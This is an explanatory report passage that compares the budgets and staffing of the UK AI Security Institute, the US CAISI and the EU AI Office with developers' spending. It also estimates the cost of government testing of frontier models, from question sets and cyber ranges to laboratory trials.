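Pour Demain's minimum of 160 staff is for GPAI supervision alone, while the total of about 160 that the Office hoped to reach by the end of 2025 included everyone in the Office. The two enforcement units had 71 staff in the summer of 2026 and would have about 111 after the planned recruitment. They would still be 49 short of Pour Demain's minimum even if all of them supervised GPAI models, which is unlikely because the compliance unit has other duties. Adding 49 people would cost between €5 million and €9 million a year at the Commission's rates.

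Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the two units needed even more staff, at least 200 between them.

The Commission has not accepted that its current work is this understaffed. In the financial statement, it considered staff levels sufficient for the Office's supervision work as of November 2025, and asked for more people only because the Omnibus would add to that work. In her reply to Müller, Virkkunen referred to the existing staff, their technical backgrounds and ENISA's support. The Commission has an interest in presenting its new requests as modest and its existing staff as adequate, but Pour Demain and Voss were also arguing for a stronger regulator. All of them gave their views before the Office had used its enforcement powers.

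### What changes after 2027

The EU's current seven-year budget framework and the Digital Europe programme both end in December 2027. In July 2025 the Commission proposed merging Digital Europe and several other industry and technology programmes into a European Competitiveness Fund. The Office's contract staff and outside evaluators would then need money from the new fund, where they would compete with a wider range of projects. Anyone tracing the Office's costs would have to match the old budget lines to new ones.

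In the Omnibus statement, the Commission expected the new tasks to cost €8.2 million after 2027, apparently per year, up from €7.7 million in 2027. The extra €0.5 million would pay for about five more external staff, so the larger increases that Pour Demain and Voss want would need a separate decision.

The evaluation contracts are safer in the short term than the new contract agents' posts. The Commission can pay for the evaluation contracts after 2027 from money it has already committed, but it will need new funds to replace them when they end around the turn of 2028–29. An agent who starts in mid-2027 on a one-year contract will need an extension in 2028, when the salary will have to come from the new framework.

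If the member states and the Parliament do not agree on that framework in time, the 2027 spending ceilings stay in force under the EU treaties. That would not by itself extend Digital Europe, whose legal basis covers only 2021 to 2027.

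## Comparing the budgets with each other and with developers' spending

For 2026, AISI has about $80 million and CAISI $11 million. The EU AI Office's work on evaluating frontier models costs an estimated $8 million to $12 million. Together the three have roughly $100 million a year. Four American technology companies planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, more than 7,000 times as much. That ratio is a poor guide to whether governments can afford to test models, because a test costs the same however many data centres a company builds. The cost of training a model, or a developer's own spending on evaluations, would be a better comparison, but the leading American developers seldom publish either.

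### One year and one currency

AISI's £60 million is $80.4 million at $1.34 to the pound. That rate comes from Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which put the £120 million promised to AISI at $161 million in late October 2026. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026), also from late October, put the whole package of about £600 million at $800 million. That gives $1.33, but both figures are more heavily rounded.

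Euros are converted at an assumed rate of $1.17, close to the rate at the end of 2025. The exact rate hardly matters because the EU figures are so uncertain. A ten-cent change would move the estimated cost of the AI Office's whole staff by about $2 million, but the estimate varies by $14 million depending on the mix of officials and contract staff, which is unknown.

The pound's exchange rate affects the comparison more. If the pound fell by ten cents, AISI's total in dollars would drop by $6 million, more than half of CAISI's budget, although AISI could still pay the same British salaries. The market exchange rate is better for comparing spending on computing, which cloud companies often price in dollars.

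Currency symbols also need checking before any arithmetic. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gave the extra money for Britain's Sovereign AI Fund as £60 million, but ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) mistakenly gave it as $60 million, which is a quarter less.

The table below uses each body's own budget year, which is 2026–27 for AISI, fiscal year 2026 for CAISI and calendar year 2026 for the AI Office. These years overlap only in part, but converting them all to calendar year 2026 would change the totals little. AISI's figure would combine a quarter of its revised £69 million for 2025–26 with three quarters of its £60 million for 2026–27. The result, £62.3 million ($83.4 million), is less than 4 percent above the 2026–27 figure. CAISI's total would stay at about $11 million, because the continuing resolution has kept it near that level since October.

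### The three budgets side by side

Official figures in the table come from a government or the body itself, and reported ones come from news outlets. Estimates are calculated from official or reported figures.

| | AISI | CAISI | AI Office: safety unit and evaluation contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, own currency | £60 million (official) | $11.0 million (official) | €6.9–10.1 million (estimated) |
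| Total, US dollars | $80.4 million (official, converted) | $11.0 million (official) | $8.1–11.8 million (estimated) |
| Technical staff | More than 100 (official) | 18–33 (estimated) | 21–37 (estimated) |
| Money per technical employee | Up to $804,000 (estimated) | $330,000–610,000 (estimated) | $220,000–560,000 (estimated) |
| Money passed on to outside teams | More than $20 million in grants, no period given (official) | Unknown | About $3.6 million a year in contracts (estimated) |
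| In-kind support | Public computing and access to models (official), value unknown | Access to models and staff from other agencies (reported), value unknown | Seconded experts and help from ENISA (official), value unknown |

CAISI's staff number is the least certain in the table. Transformer reported that AISI had more than three times CAISI's staff, without giving either number. If that counted only AISI's 100 or so technical staff, CAISI had at most about 33 people. If it counted all of the roughly 250 people AISI employed in August 2025, CAISI could have had up to 83. But 83 people would cost $14.3 million at NIST's planning rate, which is more than CAISI's whole budget, so CAISI could have had that many only if other agencies paid some of them.

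NIST's own papers list 93 positions for all of its AI work in 2026. CAISI has about a fifth of the money for that work, so a proportional share would be 18 positions, the low end of a range of 18 to 33. That range may still include some non-technical staff, and it leaves out most staff on loan.

For the AI Office, the low end is 21, a bare majority of the "over 40" safety staff that Pisonero Hernández reported, assuming that means 41. The high end is 37, the later press figure for the unit's staff, which the cost estimate also uses, and counts all of them as technical. Transformer reported in 2025 that the Commission had hired 27 "technology specialists" for the Office in two recruitment rounds the year before. That is within the range, though some of the 27 may work in other units or have left.

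AISI has more money per technical employee partly because the totals cover different things. Leaving out £5 million a year for grants, for example, would lower AISI's figure from $804,000 to $737,000. The EU total covers one unit and its contractors, and omits any computing that the Commission buys separately. Counting the same items in each total would probably narrow the gap, but AISI would still have at least three times as many technical staff as CAISI.

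Including the whole AI Office would raise the EU total to between $20 million and $34 million. It would also count units that do other work, such as the "Excellence in AI and Robotics" unit listed by the European Commission.

The in-kind row has no sums because none of the three bodies publishes a value for this support. For example, the AI Security Institute (AISI) announced a new research agreement with Google DeepMind, which could save AISI a great deal of money or almost none.

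The row excludes model credits worth up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic because they are for the new AI Biosecurity Lab. Counting them as AISI funding would add more than three times its cash budget.

### Testing the claim of "almost six times"

Transformer wrote in July 2026 that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding. The official totals do not produce that ratio at $1.34 to the pound:

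| AISI's budget | CAISI at $10 million | CAISI at $11.0 million | CAISI at $15 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| £60 million ($80.4 million) | 8.0 | 7.3 | 5.4 |
| £66 million ($88.4 million) | 8.8 | 8.0 | 5.9 |

Transformer's article reached the $15 million figure by adding the $10 million appropriation to half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies pay for new technology. Converting £66 million to dollars and dividing it by $15 million gives 5.9. The result stays just below six at any exchange rate between $1.32 and $1.36 to the pound, so a slightly different rate in July would not change the explanation.

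Dividing pounds by dollars without converting the currency is a mistake that leads to the same answer. It gives exactly six for both £60 million and $10 million and £66 million and $11 million, and the agreement could be mistaken for confirmation.

The £66 million was AISI's first allocation for 2025–26 and was out of date by July 2026. With the current £60 million, Transformer's method gives a ratio of 5.4. The ratio falls to 5.0 if the loan is added to NIST's figure of $11.0 million instead of to the $10 million appropriation.

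Other outlets reached different ratios by leaving the loan out. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* put CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British budget, which is consistent with a budget of £60 million. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece from September, compared "about £66 million" with $10 million, a ratio of 8.8. It also said AISI had received £240 million in 2025, but that figure is the total for the four years from 2026–27 and does not match an annual budget of £66 million.

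The UK institute's regular yearly funding is 7.3 times CAISI's (£60 million against $11.0 million). The ratio is about 5.0 based on the cash CAISI could use in 2026, which includes the loan. CAISI cannot count on another loan, and agencies normally have to repay at least part of what they borrow from the fund.

Neither ratio measures how much useful testing each body does. According to Transformer, OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. That looks like a bigger gap than 7.3 to 1, though companies choose what goes into these documents and might leave out CAISI's confidential work.

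The ratio of AISI's budget to CAISI's could rise or fall a lot in 2027. The Treasury gave no period for AISI's extra £120 million, but the same announcement listed research on AI and jobs at £10 million per year, which makes it more likely that the £120 million is a total for several years. Spread over four years, it would raise AISI's budget to £90 million (about $121 million) a year. That would be 8 times the $15 million maximum that the House Appropriations Committee proposed for CAISI. It would be 4.3 times the administration's request if that is $28.0 million, as Szakal presented it, or 4.5 times if it is the $27 million in NIST's budget submission.

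### What to divide by

AISI's budget is 0.011 percent of the largest companies' capital expenditure and about 15 percent of the estimated cost of one leading training run. The choice of comparison changes the percentage by a factor of more than 1,000.

| Denominator | Sum | Status | AISI | CAISI | All three bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure of four companies, 2026 | $725 billion | Published plans, added up | 0.011% | 0.0015% | 0.014% |
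| OpenAI's research computing, 2024 | $5 billion | Estimated | 1.6% | 0.2% | 2% |
| One leading training run, 2026 | $550 million | Extrapolated | 15% | 2% | 18% |
| One developer's safety or evaluation spending | Unknown | Unpublished | – | – | – |

The last column uses $100 million for the three bodies, with only the testing part of the AI Office.

### Capital expenditure

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, up 77 percent from $410 billion in 2025. The Financial Times compiled the total after the companies' first-quarter results, and Tom's Hardware reported it. Capital expenditure is the most reliable of the developer figures because listed companies publish it in their accounts, which is probably why people use it so often.

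Spread evenly over the year, $725 billion is about $83 million an hour. At that rate, AISI's annual budget would last 58 minutes and CAISI's would last eight minutes. The combined budgets of all three bodies would last about an hour and a quarter.

Most of that spending is unrelated to the cost of testing a model. The companies are buying buildings and chips that will last for years and will also run search engines, advertising and other firms' software. Amazon's total includes warehouses. The four companies do not include OpenAI or Anthropic, which rent computing from some of them and whose models AISI has tested.

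Suppose a company doubles its capital expenditure by building a second data centre, so that it can serve the same model to 200 million people instead of 100 million. A tester checking whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon still needs the same tasks, experts and number of runs. More users may increase the harm from a fault the tester misses, which is a reason to test more carefully, but the testing budget doesn't necessarily have to double.

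The ratio also changes for reasons unrelated to testing. AISI's revised budget for 2025–26 equalled 0.023 percent of the four companies' 2025 capital expenditure. A year later the ratio had halved to 0.011 percent, although AISI's budget had fallen by only 13 percent. If the budget had stayed at £69 million, the ratio would still have fallen to 0.013 percent because the companies' capital expenditure grew.

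Capital expenditure is a more useful denominator for judging who could afford to pay for testing. A levy of 0.01 percent on the four companies' planned spending would raise $72.5 million, almost as much as AISI's budget. The companies would barely notice the cost, but that does not show how much money a testing body needs.

In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech in April 2026, Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said that five companies controlled 70 percent of the world's AI computing. She was making a point about power and national security, but concentration is also convenient for a testing body, since most of the models it needs to examine come from a few companies.

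### One developer's research computing

Research computing is the computing a developer uses to train models and try out ideas, rather than to answer customers' questions. It is closer to what a tester has to keep up with, because it produces new capabilities, sometimes long before the public can use them.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI, estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including around $5 billion on research and training. Epoch based the estimate on press reports about the company's finances, so it is less reliable than audited accounts.

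AISI's $80.4 million equals 1.6 percent of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024, CAISI's $11.0 million equals 0.2 percent, and all three bodies' budgets together equal 2 percent. The figures are for different years, and OpenAI has almost certainly increased this spending since 2024. If it had tripled to $15 billion by 2026, the combined budgets would equal 0.7 percent of it. The three bodies also examine other companies' models, so their budgets have to cover more work than a comparison with OpenAI alone suggests.

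Even a correct 2026 figure for developers' spending would be a flawed denominator, because it could include part of the cost of government tests. If a developer runs its closed model for AISI's tests without charge, the developer pays for the computing. Free access would then make the government's share look smaller while allowing it to test more.

Developers also spend much of their research budgets on experiments that fail or lead to products with no particular danger. A tester has no reason to repeat these experiments. The ratio is more informative about monitoring a developer's work before release, where the number of new internal models matters, than about a single pre-deployment test.

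### One training run

The cost of testing a model can be compared with the cost of its training run, the long computation that produces it. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman, Fattorini and colleagues, 2024) estimated that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost about $40 million in chips and energy. This estimate spread the price of the chips over their useful life and counted only the run's share. Stanford University's AI Index used the cost of renting the computing, which is also a defensible method, and put the same run at $78 million, nearly twice as much.

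The researchers also found that the cost of the most expensive runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, the $40 million would become about $550 million in 2026, three years after GPT-4's release. This extrapolation depends heavily on the growth rate. Doubling each year would give $320 million, and tripling would give $1.08 billion.

If a training run costs $550 million, AISI's whole budget equals 15 percent of the cost of one run, and CAISI's equals 2 percent. The range for AISI is 7 to 25 percent, depending on the growth rate. These percentages are much higher than the budgets' shares of developers' capital expenditure, but they overstate what AISI can spend on testing each model, because it has to divide its budget among several models and a good deal of other work. If AISI spent its whole budget on ten models in a year, it would have about $8 million for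 each, or 1.5 percent of the cost of a $550 million run.

The final training run is also just part of a model's cost. Epoch found that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments rather than the final runs of released models. Including the experiments and researchers' salaries would lower the testers' share further.

Scaling a test to the cost of training has a more basic problem. Developers can alter a finished model cheaply, for example by training it further on a narrow task or connecting it to new tools. Such a change can affect what the model does and require a fresh round of tests, while adding only a tiny fraction to the original cost of training.

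### Spending on safety and evaluation

The fairest comparison would be between what a government and a developer each spend on the same kind of tests, but the leading developers do not publish their spending on these tests in a form that outsiders can check.

A promise by OpenAI shows why it is difficult to compare these budgets with developers' spending. In July 2023 the company said it would devote, over four years, 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. It put no dollar value on the promise. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the work, that the team responsible for the research had never received anything close to that amount. The promise also covered research on controlling future systems, which is different from testing a model that is about to go on sale.

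Safety spending is hard to separate from other spending at any company. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests makes it both safer and easier to sell to businesses. Security staff protect customer data as well as the model. Developers' totals would not be comparable if one that wanted to look responsible counted all of this as safety spending and a stricter one counted only the staff and computing used to look for dangerous capabilities.

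Developers spend some of their evaluation money outside their own companies. The Associated Press reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, had been promoting the work of independent evaluation firms, although the companies can limit these firms' access and do without their evaluations. Fees to such firms would belong in the denominator, as would the cost of running models for AISI or CAISI without charge.

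Without a figure for developers' spending on evaluations, it is impossible to tell whether they spend more than the government bodies. If OpenAI had devoted 1 percent of its estimated $5 billion of research computing to evaluations, that would have been $50 million, less than AISI's budget, while 10 percent would have been $500 million, six times AISI's budget. Both percentages are hypothetical, and the true one could lie outside this range.

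Without revealing trade secrets, developers could disclose how many full-time staff evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities, how much computing those staff use and how much outside testers are paid, all for the same year. Governments could then compare their own spending on this work with developers' spending on it. Until developers publish such figures, the cost of training a single model is the least misleading figure available to compare the budgets with, provided it is given with a range.

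### Whether a tester has to keep up

Inspectors in other fields spend far less than the companies they inspect. The Associated Press compared AI testing with the work of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, which crashes cars with dummies inside into walls and publishes the results. The regulator doesn't need a car factory to do this, and its tests don't become more expensive when a manufacturer spends twice as much on factories. Financial auditors similarly check a sample of a company's transactions because checking every one would cost too much.

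Drug review fees offer a rough comparison. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charges $4.68 million in fiscal year 2026 to review an application for a new drug that includes clinical data. The Congressional Budget Office reported in 2021 that estimates of the average cost of developing a new drug, including spending on failed drugs, ranged from less than $1 billion to more than $2 billion. The fee is therefore around 0.2 to 0.5 percent of the development cost. An equivalent fee for a $550 million training run would be $1.3 million to $2.6 million.

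But the drug comparison understates the cost of testing. The fee covers only part of the FDA's costs, and the manufacturer also pays for the clinical trials, which are the expensive part. The FDA mainly checks the results, whereas AISI and CAISI design and run many tests themselves. If governments required developers to run standard tests and hand over the full results, a public body could do more with a small budget. It would need the power to demand the results and enough expertise to spot a bad test.

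Aviation shows the risk of relying too heavily on the manufacturer. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told the Senate in 2019 that its staff had spent 110,000 hours over five years on certifying Boeing's 737 MAX. At 1,800 hours a year each, that is about 12 people working full time throughout. Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people, and investigators found that the FAA had not fully understood a flight-control system involved in both crashes. More hours might not have solved this, since Boeing had not given the FAA a full account of the system, but the case still shows that a regulator's small share of the work may not be enough.

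A closer comparison is the Commission team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Christoph noted that this team had more staff than the AI Office and years of experience in competition law to draw on. It also has a separate source of money, a yearly fee that the Commission charges the largest platforms for their supervision. The Commission sets the total from its estimated supervision costs, and each company's fee is capped at 0.05 percent of its worldwide profit. The fees for 2023 came to about €45 million, roughly twice the midpoint estimate for the AI Office's staff and evaluation contracts in 2026.

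These examples support the view that a tester can be much smaller than the industry it tests. They are weaker evidence that its budget can stay flat, because the products in those fields change more slowly than AI models. A crash test for this year's car is much like last year's, but AI testers have to keep writing new tests as models gain abilities that the old tests did not cover.

Testing an AI agent can also take more work than checking an answer. Sayash Kapoor, who researches agent evaluations, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Earlier methods would check only whether it booked the right flight, but it could do that and still make a serious mistake along the way, so testers have to look at every step. As agents take on longer tasks, testers have more steps to review and need more expert time, which is expensive.

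The number of models that need testing may rise too. AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. A dangerous capability that appears in a closed model may therefore appear sooner in an open one, leaving less time to test both.

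How fast costs rise is much less certain. In her April speech, Kendall said that AI capabilities were doubling every four months, which would make them eight times greater in a year. Testing costs need not rise at the same rate, because capability has no single unit, and testers can reuse old tasks, automate some of the marking and stop early when a model is clearly below a dangerous level. The price of a given amount of computing also tends to fall.

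Even a much slower rise would matter, because AISI's published plan keeps its budget at £60 million a year until 2029–30. If the cost of a thorough test rose 25 percent a year, that budget would pay for about half as many tests in 2029–30 as in 2026–27.

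## Costing a government test of a frontier model

A full set of automated tests on one frontier model costs roughly $250,000 in computing at list prices, but a public body pays none of that if the developer supplies the model free. The staff who design the tests and interpret the results usually cost more than the computing. On plausible assumptions, $10 million a year would pay for about nine such tests but no laboratory trial with human participants. A budget of £60 million would pay for about 60 tests and two trials.

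### The cost items in order

Before anyone runs the model, specialists choose which harm to look for, write tasks that would reveal it and decide what counts as success. The public body nearly always pays these specialists. Their cost can be checked against NIST's request to expand CAISI, which sought $16.053 million for 34 posts, or about $472,000 each. Pay and benefits make up only about $150,000 of that, or about $200,000 after adjusting for the posts NIST expected to be empty early in the year. A budget that covered only salaries would therefore leave out more than half the cost of a working tester.

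The next cost is running the model. The developer usually pays for this before a closed model's release, because the model runs on the developer's own servers. After release, a public body can buy access like any other customer. With an open, downloadable model, the tester pays for the computing but doesn't need permission, which is how CAISI could assess GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in software, science and mathematics.

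Some tests need a secure facility, which the public body normally provides. Cyber tests have to run on an isolated network so that the model cannot reach real systems. Work with classified information requires cleared staff and approved rooms and computers. Public documents seldom give their prices. IFP, a Washington think tank, argues that nobody has the resources to find out whether AI systems on the US government's classified networks have exploitable weaknesses.

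Outside experts write specialised questions and mark the answers that a computer cannot mark. The public body often pays them, as the EU AI Office does through its contracts, but industry sometimes does. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions on practical laboratory problems, according to its *Latest from the FMF*.

Marking can be expensive too. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe a mathematics project in which thirty referees reviewed 39 AI submissions, with two or three assigned to each. If each review took eight hours at $150 an hour, the marking would cost $94,000 to $140,000. The organisers would have to pay this again for every new group of models.

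A trial with human participants adds the costs of recruitment, ethics approval, pay and laboratory space. So far, industry and charities have provided much of this money.

Finally, staff have to read the model's transcripts, rule out faults in the test and write up the results. The public body pays for this work and for repeating the whole process with each new model. Even METR, a non-profit that specialises in measuring the length of tasks AI models can complete, warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its limited capacity may delay results or make it skip some releases.

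### Free access and independence

AISI and CAISI publish little about the financial terms of their access to unreleased models. AISI has given prices for some of its test runs, but those prices do not show who paid for the runs.

Free access saves money and gives the developer some control over the test. The developer can limit how many days the testers have, which version they see and how many tokens they may use. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and their number largely determines the computing bill. A developer that sets a low token limit could unintentionally make its model look less capable than it is. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8 percent of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt.

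A tester that will need access to a developer's next model has a reason to avoid quarrelling with that developer. Private test questions also pass through the developer's servers, so the tester has to trust the developer not to keep them for training.

Paying for access would solve only part of this, because an unreleased model has no list price and the developer can refuse access unless a law such as the EU AI Act compels it to grant it. A more practical safeguard would be a written agreement, made before testing starts, that fixes the token allowance and leaves decisions about publication to the tester. The tester could then buy access after release and repeat a sample of the tests to check whether the public version behaves like the one the developer supplied. Repeating a tenth of a $250,000 set of tests would cost only $25,000.

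*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the largest laboratory trial so far, shows how researchers can take industry money and keep some independence. The Frontier Model Forum and two charities funded the trial through grants. The Forum and one of the charities, Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the advisory board, which authorised publication. Funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which participants had used AI. However, staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped with the design and operations, so the trial was not fully independent of industry.

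### Unit costs for four kinds of test

Building a test and running it on one more model have very different prices:

| Kind of test | Building it | Running it on one model |
|---|---|---|
| Automated question set | $0.4 million to $2.9 million | About $4,000 for ten passes through 322 questions (estimated) |
| Long agent task | Seldom published | From about $2 to $300 per attempt |
| Simulated network attack | Unpublished | $85 per attempt with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 |
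| Laboratory trial with novices | $1.9 million, including one run | Little extra for another model in the same trial |

In a post on the lessons of the laboratory trial, METR (2026) estimated that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million to build, or about $1,240 per question. It gave a figure of $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions.

Running such a set is cheap by comparison. If a model writes 10,000 tokens per answer at $125 per million, the list price for output from Anthropic's Mythos Preview, one pass through 322 questions costs about $400. Questions that need long reasoning cost more. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) allows a million output tokens per attempt and four attempts per problem for another set, on unsolved mathematics. At the same price, a set of 50 problems could cost up to $25,000 in output alone.

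The cost of building these benchmarks also recurs. METR observes that AI models seem to beat most of them within months, after which a high score no longer helps to rule out a danger.

#### Long agent tasks

The cost of an agent's attempt at a task depends on how long the agent works and on the software around the model. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), one group spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks, or less than $2 per attempt. But running a frontier model through a benchmark once could cost $2,829. In another experiment, the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold depending on the agent's set-up.

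With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's own cyber tasks cost more, about $10 per attempt on average and just under $60 at most. A reliable result requires repeating many tasks several times. One attempt at each of 96 tasks costs about $960, and five attempts at each cost about $4,800.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model gets one attempt at each problem, with up to $300 and 72 hours of working time, so the maximum bill is $20,400 per model. A program checks the proofs, so there are no referees to pay.

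In the scored run, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems at a cost of roughly $20,000. Epoch then made less systematic attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Epoch spent more than $220,000, and Astra solved five of the problems at least once.

Individual solutions cost between $47 and $1,384, but only 14 attempts succeeded, so total spending came to nearly $16,000 per success, almost all of it on failed attempts. A government looking for a rare but dangerous ability would face the same problem, because it can predict the price of a fixed test but not the price of searching for the limit of what a model can do.

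These problems are also becoming less useful as a test. People or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October 2026, according to Epoch AI (2026), and the published solutions may be included in later models' training data.

When a test needs a human baseline, paying people can cost more than running the model. The METR (2026) suite has 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or longer. Paying one specialist $150 an hour to do each of those 31 tasks once would cost at least $37,200.

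#### Simulated network attacks

A cyber range is a simulated network that a model tries to break into. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network with about 20 machines and has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each attempt is limited to 100 million tokens. AISI ran ten attempts with Mythos Preview, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

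AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that an attempt cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so ten cost about $850. The institute estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, but it used other providers for these two models, so its actual costs may have differed.

A much higher figure of $12,500 per attempt has also circulated. Crosley's blog post *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* originally had it in the title, but later corrected it. The figure comes from charging all 100 million tokens at Mythos Preview's output price of $125 per million. At the input price of $25 per million, an attempt would cost $2,500. The true price is probably lower still, because an agent rereads much of the same text at every step, and developers charge much less for repeated text. Opus's $85 per attempt works out at $0.85 per million tokens.

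Building the network is likely to be the expensive part. If four specialists each paid $250,000 a year needed six months to build one, it would cost $500,000, nearly 600 times as much as ten attempts with Opus. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of its ten attempts, and AISI is now planning cyber ranges with active defenders, which it will have to pay for before it can run any attempts on them.

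#### Laboratory trials

Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work related to making a virus. They randomly divided 153 people into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could use frontier models, with the filters that normally block dangerous requests switched off. Participants worked alone on harmless stand-ins for the real procedure, in a laboratory with basic biological containment. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025, and received an hourly wage and a bonus for finishing.

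METR put the cost at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, for a total of about 22,600 hours. At an assumed $20 an hour, their wages would have been about $450,000, a quarter of the total cost. Computing added little to the cost, because no participant used more than 1.4 million tokens. The whole AI group therefore used at most 108 million, about as many as one attempt on AISI's range.

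Even at that price, the trial could not settle its main question. Only 5.2 percent of the AI group and 6.6 percent of the other group completed the three central tasks, far fewer than the researchers had expected. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a 90 percent chance would take about 870 participants, who would cost nearly $11 million at $12,400 each. This is an upper estimate, because some costs would not grow with the number of participants, and easier tasks or a longer trial might raise completion rates. A clear answer would still probably cost more than $1.9 million.

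A team of four worked on the trial for more than a year, and METR says good organisers were harder to find than funding. The trial also took too long to complete before any one release, since developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and launching it. METR therefore suggests running such trials about twice a year, alongside quicker tests of each model.

### Dearer at the frontier, cheaper below it

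The prices above will soon be out of date. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected the cost of running three well-known benchmarks in science, mathematics and software from April 2024 to November 2025. Running the best available model on these benchmarks became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, while the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about five to ten a year.

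Both trends can hold because they concern different models. Suppose this year's best model uses a million tokens on a task, at $10 per million, and scores 60 percent. A year later, a smaller model reaches 60 percent for $1.50, 85 percent less. The new best model costs only $5 per million tokens, but it uses 20 million tokens of reasoning and scores 80 percent. Each attempt therefore costs $100, ten times what it cost to test the best model a year earlier.

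AISI's cyber results show an example of falling costs. DeepSeek V4-Pro roughly matched the older Opus 4.5, and on the tasks that both models always solved, it cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

A government that wants to test new frontier models before release faces rising costs. Costs are falling for checking whether cheap open models have caught up with last year's dangerous capabilities, and for repeating old tests for comparison.

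The upper end of the range calls for caution because it rests on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark, and none of the three benchmarks measures a dangerous capability. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, attributes the rise to models completing longer tasks. It estimates that running a frontier model on the longest tasks it can succeed at about half the time costs roughly 3 percent of what a person would cost, and that this share has not grown. If the length of those tasks doubles every four to six months, the cost per attempt rises four- to eightfold a year, well within the range that Gundlach and colleagues found.

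Testers can slow the rise in cost by capping the number of tokens a model can use, but they lose information. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to the success rate. The last few percentage points therefore cost the most, and a capped test that leaves them out may miss the first sign of a new ability.

### Two one-year test plans

How many models a public body can test depends mainly on how it divides its money between staff and computing. The two plans below rest on these assumptions:

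- A full test of one model takes one person-year of technical work, such as six people for eight weeks.
- Technical staff spend half their time testing particular models and the other half building new tests, doing research and advising government.
- Each American employee costs $250,000 a year, including overheads. British technical staff cost £200,000 and other British staff £100,000.
- The public body pays for all computing at list prices, and £1 buys $1.34.

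The computing for one test has four parts, plus a large allowance for trial and error:

| Part of the test | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets | Five sets at $4,000 | $20,000 |
| Cyber tasks | 96 tasks, five attempts, $60 each | $28,800 |
| Other long tasks | 68 tasks, one attempt, $300 each | $20,400 |
| Cyber ranges | Three ranges, ten attempts, $425 each | $12,750 |
| Exploratory and repeated runs | Twice the total so far | $164,000 |
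| Total | | About $246,000 |

The estimate uses AISI's maximum of $60, and a figure of $425 that is five times the price of an Opus attempt, because the next model will probably cost more to run than the last. The allowance for exploratory runs is small compared with Epoch's experience. Rounded up, a test costs $250,000, or £187,000.

The two budgets then divide as follows:

| | $10 million plan | £60 million plan |
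|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 18 people, $4.5 million | 120 people, £24.0 million |
| Other staff | 6 people, $1.5 million | 80 people, £8.0 million |
| Secure facilities and IT | $0.7 million | £4.5 million |
| Outside experts and new question sets | $0.7 million | £4.0 million |
| Grants | None | £5.0 million |
| Computing for tests | 9 tests, $2.25 million | 60 tests, £11.2 million |
| Laboratory trials | None | Two, £2.8 million |
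| Left over | $0.35 million | £0.5 million |

Staff account for 60 percent of the smaller budget and 53 percent of the larger one. The smaller plan costs $417,000 per employee in total and the larger one about $402,000, both somewhat below the $472,000 per post in NIST's request. If anything, the plans therefore assume slightly too many staff for their budgets. The facilities estimates are the weakest part of the plans because they are not based on published prices.

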